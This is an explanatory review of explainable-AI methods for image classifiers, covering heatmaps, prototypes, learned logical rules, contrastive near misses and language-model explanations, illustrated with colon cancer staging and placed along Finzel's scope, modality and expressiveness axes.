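# Highlights, prototypes and verbal rules as explanations of AI decisions: what each can express and whom each serves

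## Why classifiers are explained, to whom, and in what forms

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are models that assign an input to one of several classes, such as an e-mail to "spam" or "not spam", or a tissue scan to a stage of cancer. On its own, a classifier returns a label, perhaps with a confidence score. An explanation adds an account of why the classifier returned that label rather than another. Researchers call the person who receives an explanation the explainee.

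A good deal of this work is in medicine, because image classifiers can be accurate there and mistakes can have serious consequences. Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid (2020), in *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support*, argue that physicians should not use neural networks for critical decisions until the predictions are comprehensible and robust. They consider high accuracy insufficient because an accurate model may still be biased. They also worry that it is unclear who is liable if a physician follows a model's recommendation and the patient comes to harm.

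### Opaque and readable models

A convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, turns pixel values into a label through many layers of arithmetic. Training on example images sets the numerical parameters of this arithmetic, and a single parameter rarely corresponds to anything a pathologist would recognise. An engineer can print out every parameter and still not know why a particular scan received its label. Such a model is called opaque or, more commonly, a black box.

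One broad response is to keep the opaque model and explain its decisions afterwards, for instance by computing which pixels raised the score of the winning class. The other is to use a model that a person can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a list of rules. *Explanation as a process* (2021) takes the second approach, using inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that outputs logical rules, including rules about how objects relate to one another. As a compromise, researchers can fit a readable model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the opaque one and read the surrogate instead.

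The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that are readable from the start. Finzel, Tafler and colleagues respond in *Multimodal Explanations for User-centric Medical Decision Support Systems* (2021) that readable models need explaining too, because a set of rules, like a program's source code, can be open to inspection and still be too complicated to follow.

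### One decision, explained three ways

The discussion from here on uses colon cancer staging as an example. To stage a tumour, a pathologist looks at how deep it has grown into the wall of the colon. From the inside outwards, the wall consists of the mucosa, the submucosa and a layer of muscle (the muscularis propria), surrounded by fat (adipose tissue). A tumour that has reached the submucosa is T1, one that has grown into the muscle is T2, and one that has passed through the muscle into the fat is T3. T4 tumours have grown through the outer lining of the abdominal organs or into a neighbouring organ. The "p" in a stage such as pT3 means that a pathologist determined it by examining removed tissue.

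Suppose a classifier labels a microscope scan pT3, and the pathologist asks why.

A heatmap colours the scan to show how each area affected the label, for example red where the pixels counted towards pT3 and blue where they counted against it. The red might cover a clump of tumour cells at the outer edge of the muscle and some of the fat beside it. The pathologist can see this quickly and go straight to the spot. But the colours don't show whether the label depended on the tumour touching the fat or only on both being somewhere in the picture.

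A prototype is a typical example of a class, shown next to the scan being classified. For pT3, it would be a scan in which tumour has plainly grown beyond the muscle. The pathologist compares the two and has to work out which similarities matter. The system that Finzel and colleagues built uses prototypes more narrowly, to illustrate terms in a verbal explanation. A student who reads that a tumour has invaded muscle, but does not know what muscle looks like under the microscope, can ask for a typical image of it.

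A verbal rule states a condition. In logical notation, the rule for this example looks like this:

pT3(A) ← contains(A, B) ∧ tumour(B) ∧ touches(B, C) ∧ adipose(C)

A is the scan, B and C are pieces of tissue, the arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and". So the rule is that a scan is pT3 if it contains tumour tissue that touches adipose tissue. The contact between the two is an explicit part of the reason, whereas the heatmap did not show whether it mattered.

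The rule is a simplification. Bruckert and colleagues present it for a hypothetical diagnostic domain, and Finzel and colleagues call their colon example a simulated case study. The clinical definition requires more than contact with fat: "Tumor invades through the muscularis propria into pericolorectal tissues". NCBI, the US biotechnology information centre, reproduces this definition from the eighth edition of the American cancer staging manual. The rule also assumes that a person or another program has already marked the tumour and the fat on the scan, and errors at that stage would pass into the explanation.

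### Scope, modality and faithfulness

The pT3 rule, with letters standing for the scan and the patches of tissue, applies to any scan, so it describes how the model assigns this class in general. When the letters are replaced with an actual scan and its patches, the same rule explains one decision. The general rule is a explanation with global *scope*, and the filled-in rule is one with local scope. According to Bruckert and colleagues, a global explanation shows how a model works, while a local one shows why it produced a particular output. A heatmap is local. A typical pT3 scan falls between the two, because it represents the whole class but the explainee uses it to judge a single case.

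*Modality* is the channel an explanation uses. The heatmap and the typical scan are visual, the rule is verbal, and an explanation can also combine the two. *Expressiveness* is the range of distinct statements about a model's reasons that a form can convey. For example, the rule can convey a relation such as "touches", which the plain heatmap cannot.

None of this guarantees that an explanation is true of the model. Schmid and Wrede (2022), in *What is Missing in XAI So Far?*, use *faithfulness* for the degree to which an explanation captures the information the system used. Suppose that most pT3 scans in the training data came from one hospital with a darker stain, and that the network learned to classify by the stain. A surrogate rule about tumour and fat could then match the network's output on nearly every scan without describing how the network decides. Schmid and Wrede suggest that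 if two methods, or two settings of one method, give different explanations for the same decision, at least one of the explanations is probably unfaithful. Their example is LIME, a popular highlighting method whose highlights change with how the software divides the image into patches.

*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) measures how much of an opaque model's output an explanation can account for. The model, a neural network, learned from 3,652 cases to predict survival, which is a different task from staging. The features that pathologists routinely record, including tumour stage, accounted for only 18% of the variation in its risk scores. Software then sorted small image patches into 200 groups by visual similarity, and these groups accounted for 73% to 80%. Three pathologists described sample patches from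 the ten most informative groups. The group most strongly associated with high risk showed small clusters of tumour cells next to fat. This is close to the pT3 rule, but the network was using more than tumour depth, since it predicted survival about as well among T3 tumours alone. The percentages measure how well the groups predict the scores, which is good evidence about what the network responds to, but a feature can correlate with a score without having produced it.

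A last term, *over-reliance*, means that the explainee follows AI advice when it is wrong. Suppose the tumour in the example has broken through the outer lining, which makes it pT4a. The classifier returns pT3, the heatmap highlights real tumour and real fat, and the pathologist signs the report. The heatmap may have contributed to the mistake even if it was perfectly faithful.

In practice, such mistakes can be hard to identify. In *Interobserver, intraobserver, and interlaboratory variability in reporting pT4a colon cancer*, 12 pathologists read 66 slides in late 2016. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and on 23 slides fewer than 80% of them chose the same stage. Eight read the slides again three months later and changed their own diagnosis in 3% to 30% of cases. Experiments on over-reliance need a correct answer to score people against, but at the boundary of pT4a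 the correct answer is partly a matter of opinion.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Finzel (2024), in *Human-Centered Explanations*, separates the audiences by what they already know and what they mean to do next.

Developers understand how neural networks work in general, but they have to find out how a particular network behaves on particular data. They usually lack the medical knowledge to judge whether a reason for a classification is sensible. A heatmap that highlights a smudge on the slide is useful to them because it shows them what to fix.

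Domain experts, here pathologists, want to check the model. They look for structures that fit what they know, and they may want to correct a label, an explanation or the model itself. Finzel calls this validation by recognition and thinks highlighting may be enough for it, at least in clear cases. Novices in the domain, such as medical students, want to learn from the explanation what makes a scan pT3, and they learn little from a red patch over tissue they cannot name. Finzel argues that they need the reasons broken down in much more detail.

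Lay people affected by a decision are another group, easily confused with novices. Unlike a novice, a patient with a tumour does not plan to become a pathologist. Finzel compares the needs of lay people with those of patients consenting to treatment, who should understand the possible consequences of a procedure but do not need to know exactly how the surgeon performs it. Schmid and Wrede add deployers and regulators, and also describe a rival scheme that sorts people by their knowledge of AI. Under that scheme a professor of pathology may well count as a novice, so anyone comparing a study's results with Finzel's categories first needs to check what the study means by "novice".

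The line between expert and novice is also not fixed, because experts can learn from a model, as Finzel's scheme expects novices to do. The tumour-beside-fat pattern that Wulczyn and colleagues extracted from their network was not on the standard list of features pathologists record. Annotators in their study identified it with 87% to 95.5% accuracy. In 2024 *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* linked it to a sign that pathologists had described independently, direct contact between tumour cells and fat cells, and reported that pathologists can learn to score the network's version. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, an analysis of over 4,000 patients, also found more tumours with such contact in the group that a model had rated high-risk.

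### How highlighting became the default

Explanations in words came before explanations in pictures. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could print the chain of hand-written rules that had led to a diagnosis. Neural networks have no such chain to print, so when they became the main method for classifying images, researchers at first explained their decisions mostly by marking the pixels that mattered.

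Highlighting the pixels behind a decision has helped developers find faults in classifiers. In a well-known case, it revealed that an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures. End users may lack the suspicion and technical knowledge that a developer looking for faults brings to a heatmap. Many nevertheless expected highlighting to make black boxes transparent to end users and so gain their trust. Schmid and Wrede say that the field believed this "rather naively" and note that the view was criticised early on as simplistic. They cite Tim Miller, a computer scientist who in 2019 brought findings about explanation from the social sciences into AI research.

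Psychology gives some reason to expect that explanations of AI decisions will mislead people. People often believe they have understood an explanation when they have not. Schmid and Wrede write that inexperienced physicians tend to look for confirmation of a diagnosis they have already formed, and a highlighted area in roughly the right place provides it. These findings are about people in general and have been applied to AI. As of 2022, Schmid and Wrede could find almost no data on how people use AI in real settings or what explanations they need there.

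Highlighting is still used, however. The colorectal cancer detector in *Efficient deep neural networks for cancer detection on histopathology*, for example, marks the areas of a slide most likely to contain tumour. This helps a pathologist search a large slide by showing her where to look, but it doesn't tell her why the detector marked those areas.

### The open question

If highlights express too little, the natural remedy is a more expressive form of explanation. In a 2024 article, Finzel arranges a series of methods by scope, modality and expressiveness, from heatmaps at the low end to dialogues that combine rules and pictures at the high end, and names the audience each method suits. The placements and audiences are her own judgement, and she notes that evidence of usefulness for experts and novices is still missing. She, Schmid and Bruckert have all worked in the same group at the University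 of Bamberg, which builds rule-learning systems of the kind that rank high. The ranking may still be right, but this shared affiliation is a reason to want tests by other groups.

The Bamberg papers differ somewhat on what domain experts need from an explanation. Schmid and Wrede hold that experts place high demands on expressiveness. Finzel expects experts to need less detail than novices because they can fill in the rest from memory. Both views are plausible, but they imply different outcomes when a pathologist receives a rule instead of the heatmap she is used to.

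Comparing forms of explanation requires some measure of "better". Schmid and Wrede name three things an explanation should help a person do: decide whether to trust a decision, correct the system, and learn something new from it. They also revive a stricter test that Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed in 1988. A learning system passes if it raises people's own performance above what they would reach by studying the training data alone. For example, a student who has read the pT3 rule should stage the next scan more accurately than one who has only looked at labelled scans. The question is whether a more expressive form of explanation serves its audience better in this practical sense, and whether the answer is the same for the developer, the pathologist, the student and the patient.

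## How highlights, prototypes and rules are produced

What a pathologist can learn from an explanation depends on how a program computed it. For example, one program may make a heatmap of a scan by hiding parts of the scan and recording how the network's score changes, while another traces the score back through the network's layers. The two heatmaps may look alike, but a red area means something slightly different in each.

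### LIME: hiding parts of the image

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which imitates a classifier with a much simpler model that only has to match it near the case being explained. LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier.

LIME first divides the image into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the image, keeping a random number of randomly chosen patches visible in each and painting the others grey. The classifier returns a probability for the class for each copy.

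Let x be the original image, z an altered copy, and f(z) the classifier's probability for that copy. A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which patches are visible in z. LIME fits a linear model g, which gives each patch i a weight wᵢ and adds up the weights of the visible patches:

g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w_d z′_d

Here d is the number of patches. LIME chooses the weights that make the following loss as small as possible:

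L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all altered copies. The squared term is the gap between the classifier's output and the linear model's output. The factor πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, where D measures distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the result short, LIME allows only K patches a non-zero weight. It picks these with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and computes their weights by weighted least squares. The heatmap shows the weights as colours.

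Suppose a toy scan has one patch of tumour and one of fat. The classifier's probability for pT3 is 0.9 with both visible, 0.3 with the tumour alone, and 0 with the fat alone or with neither. If all four versions count equally, the linear model fits best with weights of 0.5 for the tumour and 0.2 for the fat, which give the full scan 0.7 instead of 0.9. The fit is imperfect because fat raises the probability only when tumour is also visible, and a sum of separate weights can't represent that dependence.

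Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear model. The linear model's remaining error on the altered copies gives a rough warning of this. They also mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Highlighting some patches and hiding others cannot explain that label, because every patch is sepia.

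LIME can still expose a bad classifier quickly. In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the posts held back from training. Its accuracy alone didn't reveal a problem, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

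The method is slow on images because the classifier has to process every altered copy. In 2016, explaining one decision of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes. The result also depends on the choice of grey to represent an absent patch. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind requires such a choice, and that researchers should report it along with the heatmap. The choice matters for tissue because no real scan contains flat grey patches, and a network may react to them in odd ways. The weighting πₓ is also a choice. With one specific alternative weighting and no limit on the number of patches, the same regression produces Shapley values, a division of credit that comes from game theory.

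### Relevance propagation: tracing the score back

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs access to the network's internals. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) divide the output score f(x) among the input pixels. The output neuron starts with the whole score as its relevance. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, until the relevance reaches the pixels.

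Suppose neuron i has activation xᵢ and sends it to neuron j over a connection with weight wᵢⱼ. Its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and zⱼ is the total that neuron j receives, including a constant called the bias. If Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, the basic rule sends neuron i the amount

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The relevance Rᵢ of neuron i is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the neurons above it. For example, suppose a neuron has relevance 2 and its inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1, which total 4. The inputs then receive relevance of 1.5, 1 and −0.5 in proportion to their contributions. These shares add up to 2 again, and the input with the negative contribution gets a negative share. Apart from what the biases absorb, the relevance in every layer therefore adds up to the score f(x). Bach and colleagues call this a conservation law.

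The rule breaks down when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.99 the total is 0.01, and the first input receives 300 times the relevance that its neuron had to give. One repair, the ε-rule, adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator, at the cost of losing some relevance on the way. Another, the αβ-rule, shares out relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

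Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻), with α + β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. With α = 2 and β = −1, the neuron in the example passes down 2.4, 1.6 and −2, where the basic rule gave 1.5, 1 and −0.5. Both sets sum to 2, as the conservation law requires, but the heatmap would show far stronger opposition with the new values. Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints and accept that different algorithms can satisfy them, so calling something "an LRP heatmap" does not fully describe how it was made.

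Researchers often use different rules for different layers of a network. In 2020, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule for the last layer of its tissue classifiers and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers below. It scaled the pixel values to between −1 and 1 before colouring them.

The original formulas fit layers that apply a simple function to a weighted sum of their inputs, but newer networks contain many other operations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a method that handles these operations by using a graph that software such as PyTorch already stores. When training a network, the software records every operation it performs in this graph so that it can compute gradients backwards through them. DynamicLRP sends relevance along the same graph, one operation at a time.

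### Grad-CAM: weighting the feature maps

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which traces a decision back to an image network's last convolutional layer rather than all the way to the pixels. This layer produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each show where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM combines these grids into one, weighting each by how much it affects the score for the class.

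Write Aᵏ for feature map k, Aᵏᵢⱼ for its value in row i and column j, yᶜ for the score of class c before the network turns scores into probabilities, and Z for the number of cells in the grid. The weight of map k is

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The derivative gives the rate at which the class score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly, and the formula averages this over all the cells. The heatmap is then

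Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell in which their values are 2 and 1 gets 0.5 · 2 − 0.2 · 1 = 0.8. A cell with the values 0 and 3 comes to −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these cells probably belong to some other class, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. A pathologist looking at a Grad-CAM map therefore can't tell tissue that counted against pT3 from tissue that made no difference.

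In the networks used in the Grad-CAM paper, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. Software stretches this grid to the size of the image, which produces the soft blobs typical of the method. Grad-CAM takes much less computation than LIME because it needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

The averaging in the first formula can mislead because a pattern may raise the score in one corner and lower it in another. The two effects then partly cancel, and the map gets a weight that is wrong for both places. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging and multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell. The result reflects the model more closely but looks less smooth.

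The choice of layer also matters. Finzel describes a tool by Mohammed and colleagues that applies Grad-CAM to intermediate layers of a tissue classifier. Pathologists judged the maps by eye, and the intermediate layers were important for capturing the tissue structures needed for correct classification, some of which a map from the last layer alone would have missed.

### Prototypes from data and prototypes inside the network

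The simplest prototype is a real case. A standard choice is the medoid, the member of a class with the smallest total distance to the other members. Which case that is depends on how distance is measured. Comparing scans pixel by pixel, for example, would mostly find a scan with average brightness and stain. SP-LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, instead chooses examples by their explanations. It runs LIME on many cases and selects a few that together represent the model's behaviour without repeating one another.

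Examples chosen in this way play no part in the decision. The network ProtoPNet, by contrast, decides by comparing an image with prototypes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained it to recognise 200 species of birds. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each of which holds a list of numbers (128, 256 or 512 of them) that describes that part of the picture. A prototype is a list of the same length, and each species has ten. The similarity between the image and prototype pⱼ is

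sⱼ = max log((‖z − pⱼ‖² + 1) / (‖z − pⱼ‖² + ε))

Here z is the list of numbers in one cell, ‖z − pⱼ‖² is its squared distance from the prototype, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network takes the maximum similarity over all the cells, so one close match anywhere in the picture is enough for a high score. In the published example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 for a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 for a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The last layer multiplies every similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species.

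Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes to minimise

classification error + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Clst is the average distance between an image's closest cell and the nearest prototype of its own class, so making it small pulls the two together. Sep is the same average for the prototypes of other classes, with a minus sign, and making it small pushes them apart. Throughout this stage the last layer stays fixed: similarity to a prototype counts 1 towards its own class and −0.5 towards any other.

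The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training image of the same class. This lets the user see the prototype, which would otherwise be a list of numbers, as a piece of an actual photograph. The replacement slightly changes the model, but Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the score of the correct class can fall, provided that the prototypes move only a short way. The third stage retunes the weights of the last layer.

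*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, gives the usual reasons for considering ProtoPNet readable by design: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and these show meaningful parts of real data. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the same network without prototypes. But the network compares patches as lists of numbers, so a user looking at the pictures still has to guess in what respect two patches are alike.

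### Prototypes for video and prototypes without data

Finzel's own prototype method shows change over time. Her group worked on recognising pain from videos of faces, using a network that detects action units, which are single facial movements such as lowering the brow. A video has too many frames for anyone to check a heatmap for each, so Finzel, Kollmann and Rieger (2021), in *Deriving Temporal Prototypes from Saliency Map Clusters*, compute an LRP heatmap for every frame and group the frames with similar heatmaps. Each group in a video yields one prototype, which shows the face with the most relevant areas marked. The prototypes keep the order of the expressions, so a clinician can follow a change in the face over a handful of pictures.

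The grouping builds on SpRAy, an earlier technique that sorts the heatmaps of many images so that developers can find a whole group of decisions that rely on an irrelevant detail. Both methods group images by what the network used, so two nearly identical frames can be placed in different groups if the network relied on the brow in one and the mouth in the other.

ProtoPNet and related methods require a specially built network and new training. More recent methods work with an ordinary classifier that has already been trained. EPIC, published in 2026, finds prototypes for such a classifier by searching through real images. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to create the prototypes, so it doesn't need real images. This could help hospitals that are not allowed to share patients' scans.

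The difficulty is that a trained network rarely keeps one visual feature in one channel (a channel being what Grad-CAM treats as one feature map). ProDG first multiplies the network's features Φ(x) by a matrix U, which amounts to turning the coordinate axes, and gets new channels Z = UΦ(x). It measures how cleanly channel c stands for a single feature by its purity:

purity = Z_c / ‖Z‖

Z_c is the activation of channel c, and ‖Z‖ is the length of the vector of all channel activations. ProDG measures both at the spot where channel c is most active. If channel c has the value 4, one other channel has 3 and the rest have 0, the purity is 4/5, or 0.8. If only channel c is active, the purity is 1. ProDG then alternates between adjusting U and adjusting the numerical prompts that steer the generator, to make the pictures for each channel as pure as possible. Two further terms keep the prompts close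 to meaningful class names and the pictures varied.

To explain a new image, ProDG takes each channel's average activation, sets it to zero if negative, and multiplies it by the channel's weight for the predicted class. It treats the channels with the highest results as the reasons and shows the user generated pictures for them, with the relevant area boxed.

Turning the axes doesn't alter the classifier's output, because ProDG builds the reverse turn into the last layer. Borycki and colleagues describe this as a mathematical guarantee of faithfulness. It guarantees that the scores stay the same, but not that a generated picture shows what the channel responds to in real images. Their user study adds little. On average, participants ranked ProDG at 1.85 and two rival methods at 1.95 and 2.20, where lower is better. Borycki and colleagues call the smaller of ProDG's two leads significant and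 the larger one not, which a test with a single threshold can't produce. Another practical obstacle for tissue scans is that the generator has to be able to draw the feature in question, and they say that specialised fields would need a generator of their own.

### Learning a rule and putting it into words

Inductive logic programming learns rules from a background theory T, which holds known facts and general rules, and two sets of examples, E⁺ (members of the class) and E⁻ (non-members). *Explanation as a process* defines the task as finding a set of rules M that, together with T, implies every example in E⁺ and none in E⁻.

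The Bamberg group uses a system called Aleph for this. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, describe its algorithm in five steps:

1. Pick a positive example that no rule covers yet. If there is none, stop.
2. Write down the most specific clause that covers this example, within limits that the user has set on which terms may appear.
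3. Look for a more general clause that uses only some of these conditions.
4. Remove the examples that the new clause covers.
5. Return to step 1.

For a pT3 scan, the clause from step 2 might state that the scan contains tumour, muscle and fat, that the tumour touches both the muscle and the fat, and that the stain is dark. In step 3, Aleph tries shorter versions. "Contains tumour" alone would also cover T2 scans, so Aleph rejects it. "Contains tumour that touches fat" covers many pT3 scans and no T2 scans, so Aleph keeps it and drops unnecessary details such as the stain. If this rule leaves some pT3 scans uncovered, Aleph picks one of them and learns a second rule.

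*Explanation as a process* demonstrates this on a toy world of animals and plants. Given 16 labelled pairs, Aleph had to learn when one living being tracks down another. It found two rules: A tracks down B if A is a carnivore and B a herbivore, or if A is a herbivore and B a plant. The formal task assumes that all the labels are correct, but pathologists often disagree about tumour stages. Finzel describes LearnWithME, an extension of Aleph in which medical experts can correct a label or the explanation itself. The system then uses the correction as a constraint when it learns again.

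If the labels come from a neural network instead of a pathologist, the same procedure produces a surrogate for the network, as in Rabold and colleagues' LIME-Aleph system.

Turning a clause into a sentence is the easy part. Each term has a stock phrase, so contains(A, B) becomes "A contains tissue B", touches(B, C) becomes "B touches C", and the arrow becomes "if". A program joins the phrases and, to explain a single decision, replaces the letters with names, as in "Scan 17 is pT3 because it contains tissue 4, which is tumour and touches tissue 9, which is fat." The prose is stiff, but every part corresponds to a condition in the rule.

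Anchors, a later method by the inventors of LIME, also produces rules but needs no background theory. It looks for a condition that is enough to hold the classifier's decision in place. Sarpong and Commey write the requirement as

P(f(x′) = f(x) | A(x′) = 1) ≥ 1 − δ

If an altered copy x′ satisfies the rule A, the classifier gives it the same class as the original x with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance such as 0.05. The rule also needs enough coverage, because a rule that applies to hardly any inputs is of little use.

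The two-patch scan from the LIME example shows the difference. Suppose the classifier returns pT3 whenever it gives that class a probability above 0.5. If the tumour stays visible and the fat is visible in half the copies, the classifier returns pT3 only in that half, so "tumour visible" is not an anchor. "Tumour visible and fat visible" is an anchor, because the classifier then always returns pT3. Anchors thus captures the combination that LIME's weights did not show clearly. But its conditions can only state which parts are present, so they cannot express "touches".

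### Choosing a near miss

A student who has read the pT3 rule may still wonder which part of it matters most. A near miss, a scan that almost qualifies, can show her. Patrick Winston proposed near misses in 1970 as an efficient way to teach concepts to a computer. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) uses them to explain concepts to people. Its algorithm, GENME, searches the available cases for near misses and ranks them by how close they are to the case in question. It then modifies the learned rule so that the rule covers the near miss but not the original case.

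In the colon example, the near miss could be a scan showing tumour and fat separated by a band of muscle. The modified rule replaces "touches" with "lies apart from", so the student sees that the decision depended on the tumour touching the fat.

How close two cases are depends again on the measure. Finzel describes a comparison of two measures on videos of people showing pain or disgust, expressions that are easy to confuse. One measure was the number of features that two videos share, and the other also depended on whether the learned rules use these features. With both, explanations using near misses were shorter than those using "far misses", the least similar cases of the other class. This is expected, since similar cases differ in fewer respects, but it shows that the selection works as intended.

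A program could also invent a near miss by altering the original case. Finzel's group preferred to select from existing data because, with few examples, an invented case may be unrealistic, such as a facial expression no one could make. However, the existing data may contain no close case, and then the contrast includes differences unrelated to the class.

### A dialogue that combines rules and pictures

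Even a short rule raises further questions, such as why the system regards a patch as fat. *Explanation as a process* describes a system that lets the user ask them one at a time. The system can answer because a logic program classifies a case by proving that the case follows from the rules. Such a program normally discards the proof and keeps only the answer, but this system stores the successful steps in a tree.

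The top of the tree is the classification, for example that a rabbit called Bobby tracks down a dandelion. The next level contains the conditions of the rule with the names filled in, in this case that Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant. Each condition has its own reasons below it, down to facts that the program has on record, such as that Bobby is a rabbit.

The user can make three kinds of request. Asking what "tracks down" means brings up the learned rules, which are a global explanation. Asking why Bobby tracks down the dandelion brings up the rule with the names filled in, which is a local explanation. The user can also ask why one of that rule's conditions holds, and can repeat this request until the dialogue reaches a recorded fact. A recorded fact has no further reason behind it, but the user can ask for a picture instead. Templates turn each answer into a sentence.

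The Bamberg group's colon cancer system works the same way, so an expert can stop after the first answer and a student can continue. The system has no model of either, since the amount of detail it shows depends on the user's questions. If no pT3 rule covers a scan, however, the system has no proof tree to display, and a near miss may be more helpful to someone who asks why the scan is not pT3.

### Free text from a language model

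Large language models have made it much easier to get an explanation in words. A developer gives the model the scan, the classifier's label and an instruction to explain the decision. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) examines the common case in which the text concerns a single decision, is written after it, and uses no information from inside the classifier. The prompt can specify the reader, the purpose and the format. In the paper's example, a system checks drone images for unusual events, such as a bus on a bike path. The prompt asks for a yes-or-no decision, a contrast between the expected and the observed behaviour, and a level of confidence.

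Text written by a language model reads better than a template sentence and can adapt to a patient as easily as to a pathologist. But a template sentence restates a rule, whereas a language model writes whatever is likely to follow from its prompt. Nejadgholi and colleagues note that these explanations tend to favour plausibility over strict faithfulness. If a network relies on the darker stain, a language model might well write a fluent paragraph about tumour cells reaching the fat, which could be correct about the pathology but wrong about how the network made its decision.

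A surrogate rule can be wrong in the same way, but a developer can run it on a thousand other scans and count how often its label matches the network's. The developer can't check a paragraph about one scan this way, because it can't be used to predict the labels of other scans.

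## Placing methods by scope, modality and expressiveness

These methods compute their explanations in very different ways, but a hospital choosing one for its pathologists will care more about what the pathologists see. Finzel classifies methods by what they present to the user, and her model is a box with three axes.

### Seven methods in a box

The vertical axis is scope, with local explanations at the bottom and global ones at the top. Modality runs from front to back, with visual explanations at the front, verbal ones at the back and combinations in between. Expressiveness increases from left to right. A method that can explain both a single decision and the general rule spans the full height of the box.

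The Transparent Medical Expert Companion, a three-year research project on colon tissue and facial expressions of pain, developed some of the seven methods and applied the others. The table lists them roughly from least to most expressive.

| Method | Modality | Scope | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | visual | local | mainly experts |
| Clustered heatmaps (SpRAy) | visual | more global | mainly experts |
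| Temporal prototypes | visual | mixed | mostly experts |
| Maps from intermediate layers | visual | mixed | medical experts |
| Correctable verbal rules (LearnWithME) | verbal | mixed | experts, also novices |
| Contrastive rules | verbal | not listed in her summary | experts and novices |
| Dialogue with rules and pictures | both | mixed | medical professionals and students |

Relevance propagation stands at the far left because it only marks pixels in one image. Finzel calls this an abstract view of a classification, which she thinks suits experts. SpRAy's groups of heatmaps suggest general patterns in the network's behaviour, so she places it higher on the scope axis, but barely further right, because the user is still looking at heatmaps.

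Temporal prototypes, which Finzel considers most relevant to experts validating a network, go further to the right because they show change over time. The maps from intermediate layers also rank above a single heatmap, because they show how the network builds larger tissue structures out of smaller parts. She does not say in her text which of these two methods is more expressive.

LearnWithME gives verbal explanations, which she considers more expressive than any visualisation because words can state relations. The system is primarily for experts, because they can correct its labels and rules, but she thinks novices could use it to understand the more complicated reasons. She considers contrastive rules, which her group tested on pain and disgust, "a little bit more expressive" still. These rules show how the model distinguishes two similar classes, which may help both experts and novices.

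The dialogue system is at the far right because it combines words with pictures and covers both general rules and single cases. A physician could use it to check a decision, and a student could use it to learn from one.

So experts appear in every row, but novices don't appear until the explanations become verbal. This fits Finzel's view that novices can use highlighted pixels only if they are told what the pixels mean.

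### An axis without a unit

The scope and modality of an explanation are fairly easy to identify. Expressiveness is harder to judge, and Finzel describes her axis only as an approximate range from low to high. The axis has no unit, so the distance between two methods has no meaning. She placed the seven methods using her own judgement, not a comparison in which pathologists or students used all of them.

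The reasons for placing a method further to the right also vary. Temporal prototypes show change over time, layer maps show parts within parts, verbal rules state relations, and contrastive rules show a boundary. Each is a plausible gain over a single heatmap. But it is unclear how to weigh these gains against each other, for example change over time against relations. The methods therefore have only a partial order, in which some pairs can't be ranked.

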